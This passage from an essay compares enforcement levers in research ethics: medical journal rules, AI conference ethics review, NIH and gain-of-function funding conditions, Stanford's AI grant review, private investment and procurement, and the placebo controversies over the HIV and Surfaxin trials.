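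A paper that one journal refuses can still be published by another. Suppose each journal refuses a bad paper half the time and the decisions are independent. The chance that four journals in a row refuse it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, so an author willing to try four journals succeeds 94% of the time. Even if each journal refuses 80% of the time, an author who tries four succeeds 59% of the time. To keep the author's chances down to 10%, every journal would have to refuse about 97% of the time.

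Real decisions are not independent. A glaring fault will put off most editors, and a discouraged author may give up after the second rejection. But the 88% publication rate suggests that authors who persist usually get published. The authors lost time, with a median of 12 months between submission to The BMJ and publication, and perhaps the prestige of a better journal. These losses matter to someone who needs a job next year, but they don't keep the work out of the literature.

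The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) can't ensure that journals follow its recommendations, because it has no way to check which ones do. It kept a public list of journals that said they followed them until April 2025, when it dropped the list because of doubts about its accuracy.

### Organs from executed prisoners

The papers on organ transplants in China raised the possibility that surgeons had taken the organs from executed prisoners who never consented. That would be much worse than late registration, which may do no harm to anyone in the trial.

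Wendy Rogers, a bioethicist at Macquarie University in Sydney, led a 2019 review of this research. Her team found 445 papers in English-language journals on heart, liver and lung transplants in mainland China, covering 85,477 operations. Of these papers, 92.5% did not report whether any organs came from executed prisoners, and 99% did not report that donors had consented. Nineteen papers stated that no prisoners' organs were used but included transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme.

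Yet 73% of the papers reported approval from an ethics committee. One likely reason is that the committees considered only the patients who received the organs. When PLOS ONE questioned a paper on hepatitis C after liver transplants, its first author replied that the study was about recipients and that the team had played no part in organ donation. According to the journal's notice, *Retraction* (2019), the approval was also dated after recruitment began. An editor would have learned nothing about the donors from a statement that the ethics committee had approved the study.

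Rogers and her colleagues called on journals to retract the papers pending investigation. Six years later, journals had retracted 44 of the 445, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025). At least 17 others still carried the formal expressions of concern that editors attached in 2019 and 2020.

Two retractions seven years apart show how slowly this worked. In July 2019 PLOS ONE retracted a study of liver transplants at the First Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University, in Guangzhou. According to *Retraction* (2019), the authors had told the journal that most of the organs transplanted at the centre between 2004 and 2008 came from executed prisoners. In July 2026 Transplant International retracted a paper about emergency liver transplants at the same hospital between 2006 and 2010. *Retraction* (2026) explains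 that the authors and the hospital had ignored repeated requests for details of the donors. By its own account, the journal had been alerted to the problem only "recently", although the PLOS ONE notice had been public since 2019.

No one had the job of following up on the review. Rogers and her colleagues did not write to the journals after publishing it. The publisher Elsevier told Retraction Watch that it first learned of the issue in August 2023, and one of its journals retracted eight papers more than two years later. Rogers thinks the recent increase may be due to Simone Francis, a volunteer with a campaign group against transplant abuse, who emailed every journal named in the review.

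Rogers argues that editors are in a strong position to raise standards by refusing papers of this kind. Editors could certainly have done better, and a journal that demanded donor records before publication would at least have avoided involvement in the abuse. It's less certain that refusal would have protected any prisoners. Many of these papers analysed the records of patients who had received their transplants years earlier, and hospitals didn't perform the operations in order to write them up. Editors have much more power over what researchers do in order to publish than over what people would do anyway, and this matters a great deal for AI.

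### Ethics review at AI conferences

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do. The best known are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. An academic's career can depend on getting papers into them, so their organisers have something like the power of medical journal editors.

NeurIPS tried to use the power to refuse publication in 2020. It required every submission to include a statement on the work's broader impact, including possible harms and benefits, and added an ethics review to the technical one. Reviewers could flag a paper, and if its technical reviews were strong, the chairs sent it to a pool of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 papers went to the advisers, and that the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement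 or removed problematic data.

Eleven out of 13 papers is a high rate of intervention, but 13 is a tiny number for a conference that receives thousands of submissions. The rules were also confusing. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the conference's call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds, while its FAQ ruled out rejection based solely on the impact statement. These rules can be reconciled, but an author could easily have concluded that the statement didn't matter.

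*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) notes that NeurIPS soon moved to a checklist, which still covered negative impacts. NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023. Under its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), reviewers check flagged papers for risks in eight areas, including human subjects, privacy, and safety and security. As written, these guidelines are broader than anything the ICMJE asks medical editors to consider, because they include harm to people outside the study.

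The penalties are mild. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says the process is not "disciplinary or punitive". The programme committee may reject a paper that has "grossly violated" the code, but only in rare cases. In the past it has given authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. This is a sensible way to teach researchers who have overlooked a problem, but it won't deter those who understand it and want to publish anyway.

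The other large conferences also rely mostly on disclosure and general principles. ICML lets authors add an impact statement to their 2026 papers that doesn't count toward the eight-page limit. ICLR has a Code of Ethics that others have copied. *Ethics* (2026), which the European conference ECML PKDD drafted in February, is modelled on ICLR's code and offers "general guidelines" for organisers and participants.

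Conferences already enforce some rules strictly. In its handbook for authors, NeurIPS (2026) warns that a researcher who hasn't updated an online profile risks rejection without review, because the conference uses profiles to detect conflicts of interest. Under ICML's 2026 rules, a reviewer who neglects their duties may have all of their own papers rejected. Compliance with these rules, as with the 2005 registration rule, is fairly easy to check. Deciding whether a paper on, say, automated hacking "grossly" violates a code takes judgement, and reviewers may disagree. AI also has no public registry of training runs that a conference could check the way medical editors check ClinicalTrials.gov.

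Even clear rules do little if nobody applies them. Besançon and Isenberg studied IEEE VIS, a leading conference on data visualisation, where researchers often test their designs on people. Its habits are probably similar to those of AI conferences, since both are part of computer science. Since at least January 2023, its publisher, IEEE, has required researchers who study people to report ethics review and consent, or to explain why they had none.

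Besançon and Isenberg read all 255 papers from the 2024 and 2025 conferences and used an AI model to double-check their reading. They found that 189 papers involved human participants. Only 26 of these reported both ethics approval and informed consent, and six of the 26 also gave an approval number. The conference published the other 163 papers, 63.9% of its total for the two years, even though they broke IEEE's rule.

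Besançon and Isenberg stress that missing statements are not evidence of misconduct, and most studies of this kind ask people to do little more than look at a screen and click. Their own papers had the same gaps, and when critics complained, investigators found that the researchers had followed whatever procedures applied but had not reported them.

Being scrutinised may have changed behaviour more than the rule did. Of the six papers with complete statements, five had authors who belonged, or had once belonged, to a single French research group. Members of that group had written papers with Besançon and Isenberg and had come under the same scrutiny. Six papers are too few to prove much, but Merck's records also improved when editors announced that they would check them. IEEE VIS has put the publisher's rule into its submission guidelines for 2026, though it is not yet clear whether reviewers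 will enforce it.

### Results that never reach an editor

If NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR agreed on a strict common rule and enforced it perfectly, it would apply to academics and those company researchers who want to publish. It wouldn't constrain a company's decision to train or sell a model, because neither requires a paper.

Companies usually describe their models in reports that they write and publish themselves, and they choose what to include. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left details of the model's size, hardware and training data out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. A medical journal could have sent such a manuscript back, but this report did not go through an editor. California now requires transparency reports, but companies publish these themselves too.

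Outsiders struggle to estimate how much frontier research never leaves the companies, because they can't count results they have never heard of. The medical editors of 2004 had the same problem with hidden drug trials, so they made researchers register trials at the start, before anyone knew whether the results would be worth hiding. This worked because drug companies wanted a respected place to report the trials that went well. AI companies have less need of journals, because they can show that a model works by letting people use it.

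Conferences have some influence over companies' researchers. Many of them trained as academics and may want to keep publishing, so a company that got its researchers barred from the main conferences might find it harder to recruit. If the conferences acted together, as the 11 journals did, they could make publication conditional on something a reviewer can look up, such as a published safety framework or an outside test of the model. A company that cared more about secrecy or speed could still tell its staff not to submit.

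Refusing to publish also has a drawback in AI that it didn't have for the ICMJE. Medical editors wanted more information made public and could get it by making registration a condition of publication. A conference that turns away a company's paper on the dangers of its own model may leave the public knowing less about those dangers, without delaying the model. If the paper itself is dangerous because it describes a method of attack, the authors can post it online immediately.

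## Funders that attach conditions to money

A journal can refuse a study only after the work is done. A funder can intervene earlier, because most university researchers can't start without a grant, and it can stop paying halfway through. It deals with the university as well as the individual, so one researcher's mistake can put colleagues' funding at risk.

### Conditions, assurances and suspension

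The US Public Health Service began to use this power in February 1966. Three years earlier, doctors at a Brooklyn hospital had injected live cancer cells into patients without telling them what the injections contained. Under the new policy, an institution could get a grant for research on people only if a committee of the investigator's colleagues reviewed the work first. The committee had to consider the participants' rights and welfare, the method of obtaining consent, and the risks and benefits. The Declaration of Helsinki did not mention committees until 1975, nine years after the funder required them.

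Later federal rules turned the condition into a standing agreement between each institution and the US government. *Human Subjects Protections*, part of the grant conditions of the US National Institutes of Health, requires an institution to have a written assurance, approved by the federal Office for Human Research Protections, in which it promises to follow the federal rules. The institution must also certify that an ethics committee has reviewed the research, unless the research is exempt. For many years an assurance had to name a statement of ethical principles, and the Declaration, a doctors' guideline, was an acceptable choice.

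If an institution breaks its promise, the office can suspend the assurance, and all the federally funded studies that depend on it must stop. In July 2001, the office did this to Johns Hopkins University, which received more federal research money than any other American university. Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, had died after inhaling hexamethonium in an asthma study. The researchers had missed reports from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage. Federal investigators also found that the university's ethics committee had approved most studies without discussing each one at a full meeting. The suspension stopped nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people, more than 2,000 studies, though patients could continue treatment if stopping would harm them.

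The government lifted the suspension within days, on condition that Hopkins review its studies again, and the university added committees to handle the work. Few penalties in research ethics have forced such a large institution to change so quickly. The penalty was also crude, because almost all the researchers it stopped had nothing to do with Roche's death. A regulator can't keep a whole medical school closed for long, and probably won't threaten to close one over a small violation.

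NIH also makes its laboratory safety guidelines on recombinant DNA a condition of its grants. The guidelines followed a moratorium by scientists in the 1970s. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would also cover natural pathogens and toxins. Each institution would have to submit a written assurance for NIH to approve, and renew it every four years.

### Whether funded researchers comply more

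The best recent figures come from the study of trials submitted to The BMJ. Among trials with non-profit funding, Blanco and colleagues counted 119 that were not properly registered in advance and 152 that were, so the odds of not being properly registered were 0.78. Among trials with no funding or none reported, 45 were not properly registered and 11 were, so the odds were 4.1. The odds ratio is therefore 0.19, or 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.41) after adjusting for differences such as sample size and region.

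Funders' conditions may not have caused that large difference. A team that can win a grant probably has experienced staff who know the rules, and might have registered its trial anyway. Authors who forget to mention their funding may also be more likely to forget to register. Trials with company funding did nearly as well, with an odds ratio of 0.27, although there were only 40. If public funders' rules were the main cause, we would expect their trials to do clearly better than the companies' trials, but the study found no significant difference between types of funder.

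Evidence from nursing research is weaker still. *Reporting of ethical approval and informed consent in clinical research* (Wu, Howarth and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 1,284 studies from five leading nursing journals. Of the studies that mentioned financial support, 95.2% reported ethics approval, compared with 91.9% of the others. The difference in reporting of informed consent was not statistically significant. These figures also measure only what authors reported, and funded authors may simply be more used to filling in forms.

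The Hopkins case is better evidence that funding conditions change behavior, because the university changed its procedures as a direct result of losing its assurance. Still, extra ethics committee meetings are a modest burden for a rich university. Getting scientists to give up experiments they want to do is a harder test of funders' influence.

### Experiments that could start an epidemic

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains might become dangerous and to prepare vaccines. If a virus escapes, most of the people at risk are outside the laboratory and have not consented to that risk, which makes this research the closest parallel in biology to dangerous AI development.

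In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. In *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025) draw on their experience of this review, whose board included a bioethicist.

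A broader policy followed in 2024, but it never took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it was due to start on May 6, 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order directing that it be revised or replaced within 120 days. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research".

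The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy. That month, Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

The new policy bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and have any of seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the ban, and their institution must certify the answer. A single federal body will review borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of those that scientists said were not covered. Scientists who realise during a project that it may fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

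An institution that breaks these rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Recipients must also agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from someone who lied to get money.

Researchers stop work when the money depends on it. Forty projects that funders paused in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over new US rules for high-risk pathogen research. But about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told Huxiu that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. ASM, the American microbiologists'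 society, objects that the banned categories are so broad that they will weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The pause has also lasted longer than planned. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated July 28, said the agency would keep the projects on hold until its own requirements were ready. Agencies had 120 days, until November 17, to publish guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still had the policy under future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance.

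None of these measures banned privately funded work.

| Measure | Federally funded work | Privately funded work |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, 2014–2017 | No new money for certain influenza, SARS and MERS experiments | Officials asked laboratories to pause voluntarily |
| Policy of 2024 | Wider review of risky research; never took effect | No ban |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Suspension of potentially dangerous projects | Left for later action |
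| Policy of July 2026 | Ban on seven kinds of experiment, with review of borderline cases | Institutions with federal money must report it; others need not |

A 2022 case shows how this gap can matter. Researchers at Boston University made a hybrid coronavirus by adding the omicron variant's spike protein to an early strain. The university argued that it did not need NIH's clearance because it had paid for the experiments itself, and NIH grants had only helped to develop some of the tools. The university's biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, but NIH, the agency with the most money to withhold, had not.

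The 2026 policy narrows this gap for universities, which must tell their main federal funder every year about any privately funded research of this kind. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, though failing to do so may count against it if it later seeks a grant or contract. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law.

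Purely computational research is also outside the ban, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concern. A scientist may use AI to design a more dangerous virus, but the policy applies once the scientist proposes to make it. The policy mentions the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Officials will form a group to monitor those risks.

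### Stanford's review of AI grants

Under federal rules, American ethics committees are supposed to ignore the "possible long-range effects" of applying a study's findings. In 2020, Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review to examine those effects in AI research. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how the review works and what happened in its first year.

Applicants for grants from Stanford's main AI institute submit a short statement with their proposal, describing the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and what they will do about them. Early applicants tended to argue that the harms were unlikely, so the organisers began to ask for specific design decisions. The institute first selects proposals on scientific merit. At least two academics from different fields then read each one and score their concern from 1 to 5. The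 panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond. The institute releases the money only after the review is complete, but it can overrule the panel.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six of them for large grants. It asked for a response from all six and from ten of the 35 smaller projects, and eventually supported every proposal.

Of the 35 lead researchers on small grants, 23 answered a survey. Of those, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. But Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes before the review, and some applicants had chosen this grant programme because of the review. The respondents had also just passed, which may have improved their opinion of the panel.

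Two projects show how demanding the panel was. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. The panel asked for specific safeguards. The team replied with plans for protecting data and promised to explain the privacy features in its papers, but didn't address what should happen if a company later sold the technology. The panel accepted this. Another team was developing an algorithm to predict whether chemicals are toxic and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. According to Stanford HAI (2024), the panel asked for stronger precautions, and the researchers consulted federal officials, industry and other scientists. They found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for more help, which led the panel to develop a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

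Stanford's review therefore seems good at helping cooperative researchers notice risks they had missed. By November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals, and deliberate misuse was a concern in 61% of the AI institute's projects. There is much less evidence that it can stop a project a researcher is determined to pursue. A rejected applicant could also look for money elsewhere, as authors rejected by one journal submit to another.

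Public funders have been slower to ask about harm. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme reviewed the ethics of every proposal it considered funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants listed the ethical issues and experts then checked for others. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) asks applicants about their work's "broader impacts", but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* points out that funders' criteria tend to mention only benefits, so applicants have little incentive to describe harms. In a 2022 law, Congress urged that reviews of federal awards consider ethics, safety and security, and two years later NSF was still asking the public how to do this.

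Since September 2025, NIH has had a strict condition on AI authorship of grant applications. If AI substantially developed an application, NIH does not consider it the applicant's original ideas. If NIH discovers the AI use after making an award, it can suspend or end the grant. NIH has no comparable rule that makes an AI grant depend on how dangerous the resulting model might be.

### The scale of private money

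Even a strict public funder would control only a small part of the money behind AI. In January 2025, Stanford HAI (2025) announced $2.37 million for 32 teams, or about $74,000 each. In roughly its first four years, Stanford's review covered a little over $67 million in research funds. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in February 2026 that it expected to invest $175 billion to $185 billion in capital that year, which is about $67 million every three hours or so.

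Much of Alphabet's spending goes to data centres that also run its search engine and cloud business, so not all of it pays for frontier research. But even a tenth of it would be about twice the NSF's annual budget of roughly $9 billion, which covers fields from astronomy to economics. Losing a public research grant may force a university laboratory to close, but it would barely affect a company like Alphabet.

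### Who else could withhold something

Investors are the most obvious substitute for a public funder, since AI companies that are not yet profitable have to keep raising money from them. They could make each payment depend on an outside safety test, much as a funder can make a grant depend on ethics approval. Investors already attach conditions when they care enough. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $30 billion in OpenAI, but reserved the right to invest much less if OpenAI had not restructured as a for-profit company by the end of the year. OpenAI completed a restructuring that October.

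SoftBank's condition had nothing to do with safety, and investors have little incentive to add one that does. A shareholder's possible gains are very large, but they can lose only the money they put in, even if the company causes far more damage. An investor who insists on a slow, careful release may also lose the deal to one who doesn't.

Cloud providers are in a stronger position in some ways. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, only a few companies can rent them out on that scale, and a provider can cut off access during training. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli military unit after reports of mass surveillance, which showed that a provider will sometimes act against an important customer. But Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so they would be punishing companies they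 partly own. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, where no outside provider can cut them off.

An insurer has a better reason to care about safety, because it has to pay when something goes wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. W. R. Berkley and several other insurers instead sought permission from US regulators in late 2025 to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An exclusion might make an AI developer's customers more cautious, but a developer that can release its model without insurance doesn't have to satisfy an insurer. The worst accidents could also cost more than any insurer can pay.

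Governments are large customers, and the US government has already put conditions on the AI it buys. An executive order of July 2025 required agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke those terms, the supplier may have to pay the cost of removing the system. The government could use the same kind of contract to require security tests before it buys a model.

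The US government has also used its buying power against a company's own limits. A buyer's conditions can make AI safer only if the buyer wants safety. In February 2026, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court.

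AI funders could copy another method from biology. According to Harvard Medical School's summary of NIH guidance, researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy by July 13, 2027. NIH doesn't fund those suppliers, but it can influence them through the scientists who buy from them. A public AI funder could likewise require its researchers to pay only for models that have passed an outside test. The rule would cost little to introduce, though universities are probably a much smaller share of the market for AI than for synthetic DNA.

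## The dispute over placebo controls

Funders can enforce a code, but they can also pay for research that the code forbids. In the 1990s NIH and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funded trials in which some pregnant women with HIV received a placebo, even though doctors already had a drug that protected babies from infection. The Declaration of Helsinki required researchers to ensure that every patient in a study received the best proven treatment.

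The argument over those trials led the WMA to rewrite its rule on placebos four times in thirteen years, and it helped lead the US drug regulator to abandon the Declaration. Governments and drug companies had strong reasons to resist giving up placebo groups. While registering a trial takes little more than a form, doing without a placebo group can make a trial several times larger or leave its sponsor unsure what the results mean.

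### What a placebo group is for

Many patients improve without effective treatment, so researchers need a comparison group to judge whether a drug works. In a placebo control, researchers give that group an inert treatment, while in an active control they give it an existing treatment that works.

Some scientists think a trial with an active control but no placebo group can mislead. Suppose 50 of 100 patients with depression improve on a new drug, and 50 of 100 improve on an old one. Both drugs may work, or neither may have done anything, because the patients had mild depression and just as many would have improved on a sugar pill. If the trial also had a placebo group, and only 30 of its 100 patients improved, the drugs probably worked. Researchers call a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one "assay sensitivity".

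Psychiatry is especially prone to this problem. Melamed, Doron and colleagues (2009), in *Ethical and Scientific Perspectives of Placebo-controlled Trials in Schizophrenia*, point out that psychiatrists often measure symptoms by interview and observation, and that some accepted drugs have not always beaten a placebo. In different studies, between 3% and 26% of schizophrenia patients responded to placebo. A drug that helped a quarter of patients could therefore look impressive or useless, depending on which of those figures it was compared with.

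Placebo controls also allow smaller trials. Suppose a new drug helps 50% of patients and a placebo helps 30%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 90 patients in each group to detect the difference. To show instead that the new drug is no more than ten percentage points worse than an old one that also helps 50%, researchers need about 390 in each group. The smaller trial is cheaper and quicker, and it exposes fewer people to a drug that may not work.

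None of this explains why a particular patient should go without a treatment that works. Opponents of placebo controls, as Skierka and Michels summarise them, hold that a doctor's duty to the patient outweighs what society might learn. They also argue that an active control is more useful because it shows whether the new drug is better or worse than the one patients already take. Researchers can sometimes avoid the conflict with an add-on trial, in which everyone gets the standard treatment plus either the new drug or a placebo. The disagreement matters a great deal when untreated patients die, but may not matter much for a condition like hay fever.

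### Pregnant women with HIV

In December 1993 the monitors of an American trial known as 076 interrupted it because the drug AZT was working so well at keeping pregnant women with HIV from infecting their babies. The treated women took AZT during the last two trimesters of pregnancy and received it by drip during delivery, and their babies took it for six weeks. About 8.3% of these babies were infected, compared with 25.5% of those whose mothers had a placebo, a difference of about 170 infections per 1,000 births.

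The full course soon became standard in rich countries. Bayer (1998) notes in *Racist exploitation or exploitation of racism?* that the AZT alone cost $800, which put it out of reach of the countries where most of the world's estimated 580,000 newly infected infants were born. Researchers therefore wanted to test shorter and cheaper courses. In 1994 the World Health Organization advised that placebo-controlled trials were the best way to get quick and valid results. Of the 16 trials in developing countries, 15 used placebos. The CDC or NIH funded nine of these, other governments funded five, and the United Nations AIDS programme, UNAIDS, funded one.

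Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, doctors at the American consumer group Public Citizen, attacked the trials in the New England Journal of Medicine in September 1997. They said a trial is ethical only if experts are genuinely unsure which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. They argued that after 076, no one could be unsure whether some AZT was better than none. They wanted researchers to compare a short course with the full one, and were confident they could design a short course that worked about as well. Public Citizen's *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials Which Administer Placebos* told the US health secretary that both US-funded studies in the United States gave every woman an effective drug.

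Angell (1997), in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, an editorial in the same issue, relied on the wording of the Declaration, which required the "best" treatment for control groups and not the local one. Angell compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed 412 poor black men with untreated syphilis between 1932 and 1972, even after penicillin became available. The defenders of Tuskegee had said that the men would probably have gone untreated anyway, and Angell heard the same excuse in the case for the HIV trials. (The editorial credited the Declaration to the World Health Organization, so even its defenders could be vague about who had written it.)

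The journal's editors had trouble applying the principle themselves. The same issue contained a trial from Uganda in which some adults with HIV received a placebo instead of drugs to prevent tuberculosis, although US authorities had recommended considering such drugs since 1990. The editors deliberated for a long time and published it despite some disagreement. Angell thought the placebo was defensible because the evidence for the drugs in people with HIV was still uncertain. She did not accept the argument that Ugandans would have received nothing otherwise.

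Two weeks later, the heads of NIH and the CDC replied in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (Varmus and Satcher, 1997). They called the comparison with Tuskegee unfair. They said that no one had shown that the 076 course worked in the countries concerned, and that those countries could not pay for it. Health ministers needed to know whether a short course was better than nothing, and how safe it was, before they spent scarce money on it, and only a placebo group would give a definitive answer. Varmus and Satcher also said that scientists and officials in the host countries had agreed to the design. A defence in Time went further and said that Africans had created the trials for Africans.

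The argument about definitive answers has some force. Suppose 20% of babies were infected after a short course. If 40% would have been infected at the same hospital without treatment, the course halved the risk, but if 20% would have been, it did nothing. Published rates of transmission varied about that much. In an editorial printed after Angell's, Msamanga and Fawzi gave rates of 30 to 45% in African studies and 7 to 30% in European and American ones. Some critics suggested using local records of untreated women for comparison, but that would have required good records.

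The first result came from Thailand in early 1998. The New York Review of Books reported that a short course costing $50 cut transmission by 40 to 50%. That was less than the full course achieved, so Lurie and Wolfe had been too optimistic, and a trial comparing the two courses might have shown only that the short one was worse. But the short course could prevent many more infections for the same money. If we take the untreated rate from the American trial and count only the price of the drug, $8,000 buys full courses for ten women, preventing about two infections, or short courses for 160 women, preventing between 16 and 20.

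This shows that the question was worth asking, but not that the sponsors were entitled to leave some women untreated to answer it, especially as they could have afforded AZT for the limited number of women in the trials. Bayer thought both sides had argued about methodology to avoid talking about money. Varmus and Satcher declined to argue that placebos added no risk for women who would have received nothing, or that a placebo design needed fewer women, perhaps because either argument would have sounded like an admission that they were using the poor. Bayer also rejected the comparison with Tuskegee, since these women had consented (however imperfectly) and review committees had examined the plans. He blamed the world economy that made an effective drug unaffordable, and thought the trials would have been unnecessary in a just world.

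### The rule of 2000

The sentence that Angell quoted dated from 1975. It assured every patient, including those in a control group, of the best proven treatment, but it did not mention placebos. Read literally, it also ruled out giving anyone a new drug when an old one worked, which the WMA can't have meant. In 1996 the WMA added that researchers could use an inert placebo if no proven treatment existed. Few people noticed the change until the HIV trials became controversial the following year.

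The American Medical Association then tried to loosen the rule. Its 1997 draft replaced the "best proven" treatment with "appropriate" care and allowed placebos whenever a scientifically and ethically sound protocol justified them. Kuroyanagi later suspected that loosening the rule had been the draft's main purpose, although most of the early argument was about therapeutic and non-therapeutic research.

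Robert Levine, a Yale professor who had sat on the panel that recommended placebos for the HIV trials, wrote the next draft. It promised patients the best proven treatment "that would otherwise be available" to them, so a woman in a country without AZT was promised nothing. Lurie and Wolfe (1999), in *Letter in the Lancet Responding to an Article on HIV/AIDS Prevention Trials*, warned of attempts to weaken the Declaration, and the draft failed. The WMA's secretary-general later called the draft useful because it "defined exactly what we didn't want".

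The final argument took place in Edinburgh in October 2000. According to Kuroyanagi, the ethics committee was still deadlocked after 11:30 p.m. on the night before the General Assembly, with South Africa and Brazil refusing to compromise. The members took a break while the drafters wrote another version. Around midnight, they unanimously approved this eighth draft, which they had seen only on a PowerPoint slide. The draft required researchers to test a new method against the best current one and allowed placebos only where no proven method existed. This was essentially the 1996 rule, but the WMA had now considered and rejected the case for local standards.

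Forster, Emanuel and Grady (2001) complained in *The 2000 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki* that outsiders had only two weeks to comment on the final proposal. The new paragraph showed signs of haste. It still left unclear whether "best current" meant the best in the world or the best in the country of the trial. It also seemed to forbid add-on trials, which deprive no one of standard treatment.

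Forster and colleagues' deeper objection was that every country has to decide which treatments it can afford, so patients have no right to every drug that exists somewhere, and a trial that withholds an unaffordable drug does not violate their rights. Forster and colleagues worked at NIH, which had a stake in the matter, but their criticism of the drafting is hard to fault. Their argument from rights is weaker, because it explains what a poor government owes its citizens better than what a rich foreign sponsor owes the few hundred people it recruits.

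### Premature infants in Latin America

A new dispute arose within months. Discovery Laboratories, a Pennsylvania company, was developing Surfaxin, a drug for respiratory distress syndrome. The syndrome affects premature babies whose lungs lack surfactant, a substance that helps the air sacs inflate. The FDA had approved four other surfactants since 1990, but the company still planned a trial in Latin America in which 325 babies would receive a placebo.

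Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting that HHS Halt Plans for Unethical Placebo-Controlled Study of Drug* (2001) estimated that 17 of the 325 premature babies in the placebo group would die because they were not given surfactant. The FDA put mortality among premature babies in the countries concerned at 30% or more. Public Citizen used the 30% figure, and assumed that respiratory distress syndrome caused half of those deaths and that surfactant would prevent 34% of the deaths from the syndrome (325 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.34).

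This was a rough estimate. The 34% came from an odds ratio, which exaggerates the fall in risk when deaths are common, and correcting for that gives about 15 deaths. But the trials behind the 34% figure counted deaths from every cause. If surfactant reduced all deaths to the same extent, the toll would be about 26.

The company was considering hospitals in Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and Mexico that had no surfactant. In Europe it planned to give every baby either Surfaxin or an approved drug. The FDA acknowledged in internal documents that a placebo trial would be "considered unethical in the USA". In January 2001 the agency discussed the plan at an internal meeting about placebos in life-threatening diseases. The meeting's title included the question "is the developing world the answer?"

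At first the company made concessions but kept the placebo group. Its chief executive told Public Citizen that the trial would have a third group, on an approved surfactant, and that host countries could buy Surfaxin very cheaply for ten years if it worked. In early April the company dropped the placebo group, amid what Attkisson, in the CBS News report *Medicine vs. Morality*, called "an outpouring of criticism". Attkisson also reported that the FDA had encouraged the original plan, not just considered it.

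Public Citizen's *Placebo-Controlled Drug Trial in Latin America Redesigned* (2001) said that the first design clearly violated the 2000 version of the Declaration and that the new one complied with it. But the company was under no legal pressure to follow that version, because the FDA had just told the industry that it would not use the 2000 text. Bad publicity is a likelier reason for the change. The Declaration gave critics a recent international text to quote, though most people who heard about the plan on television would have been shocked even without a code.

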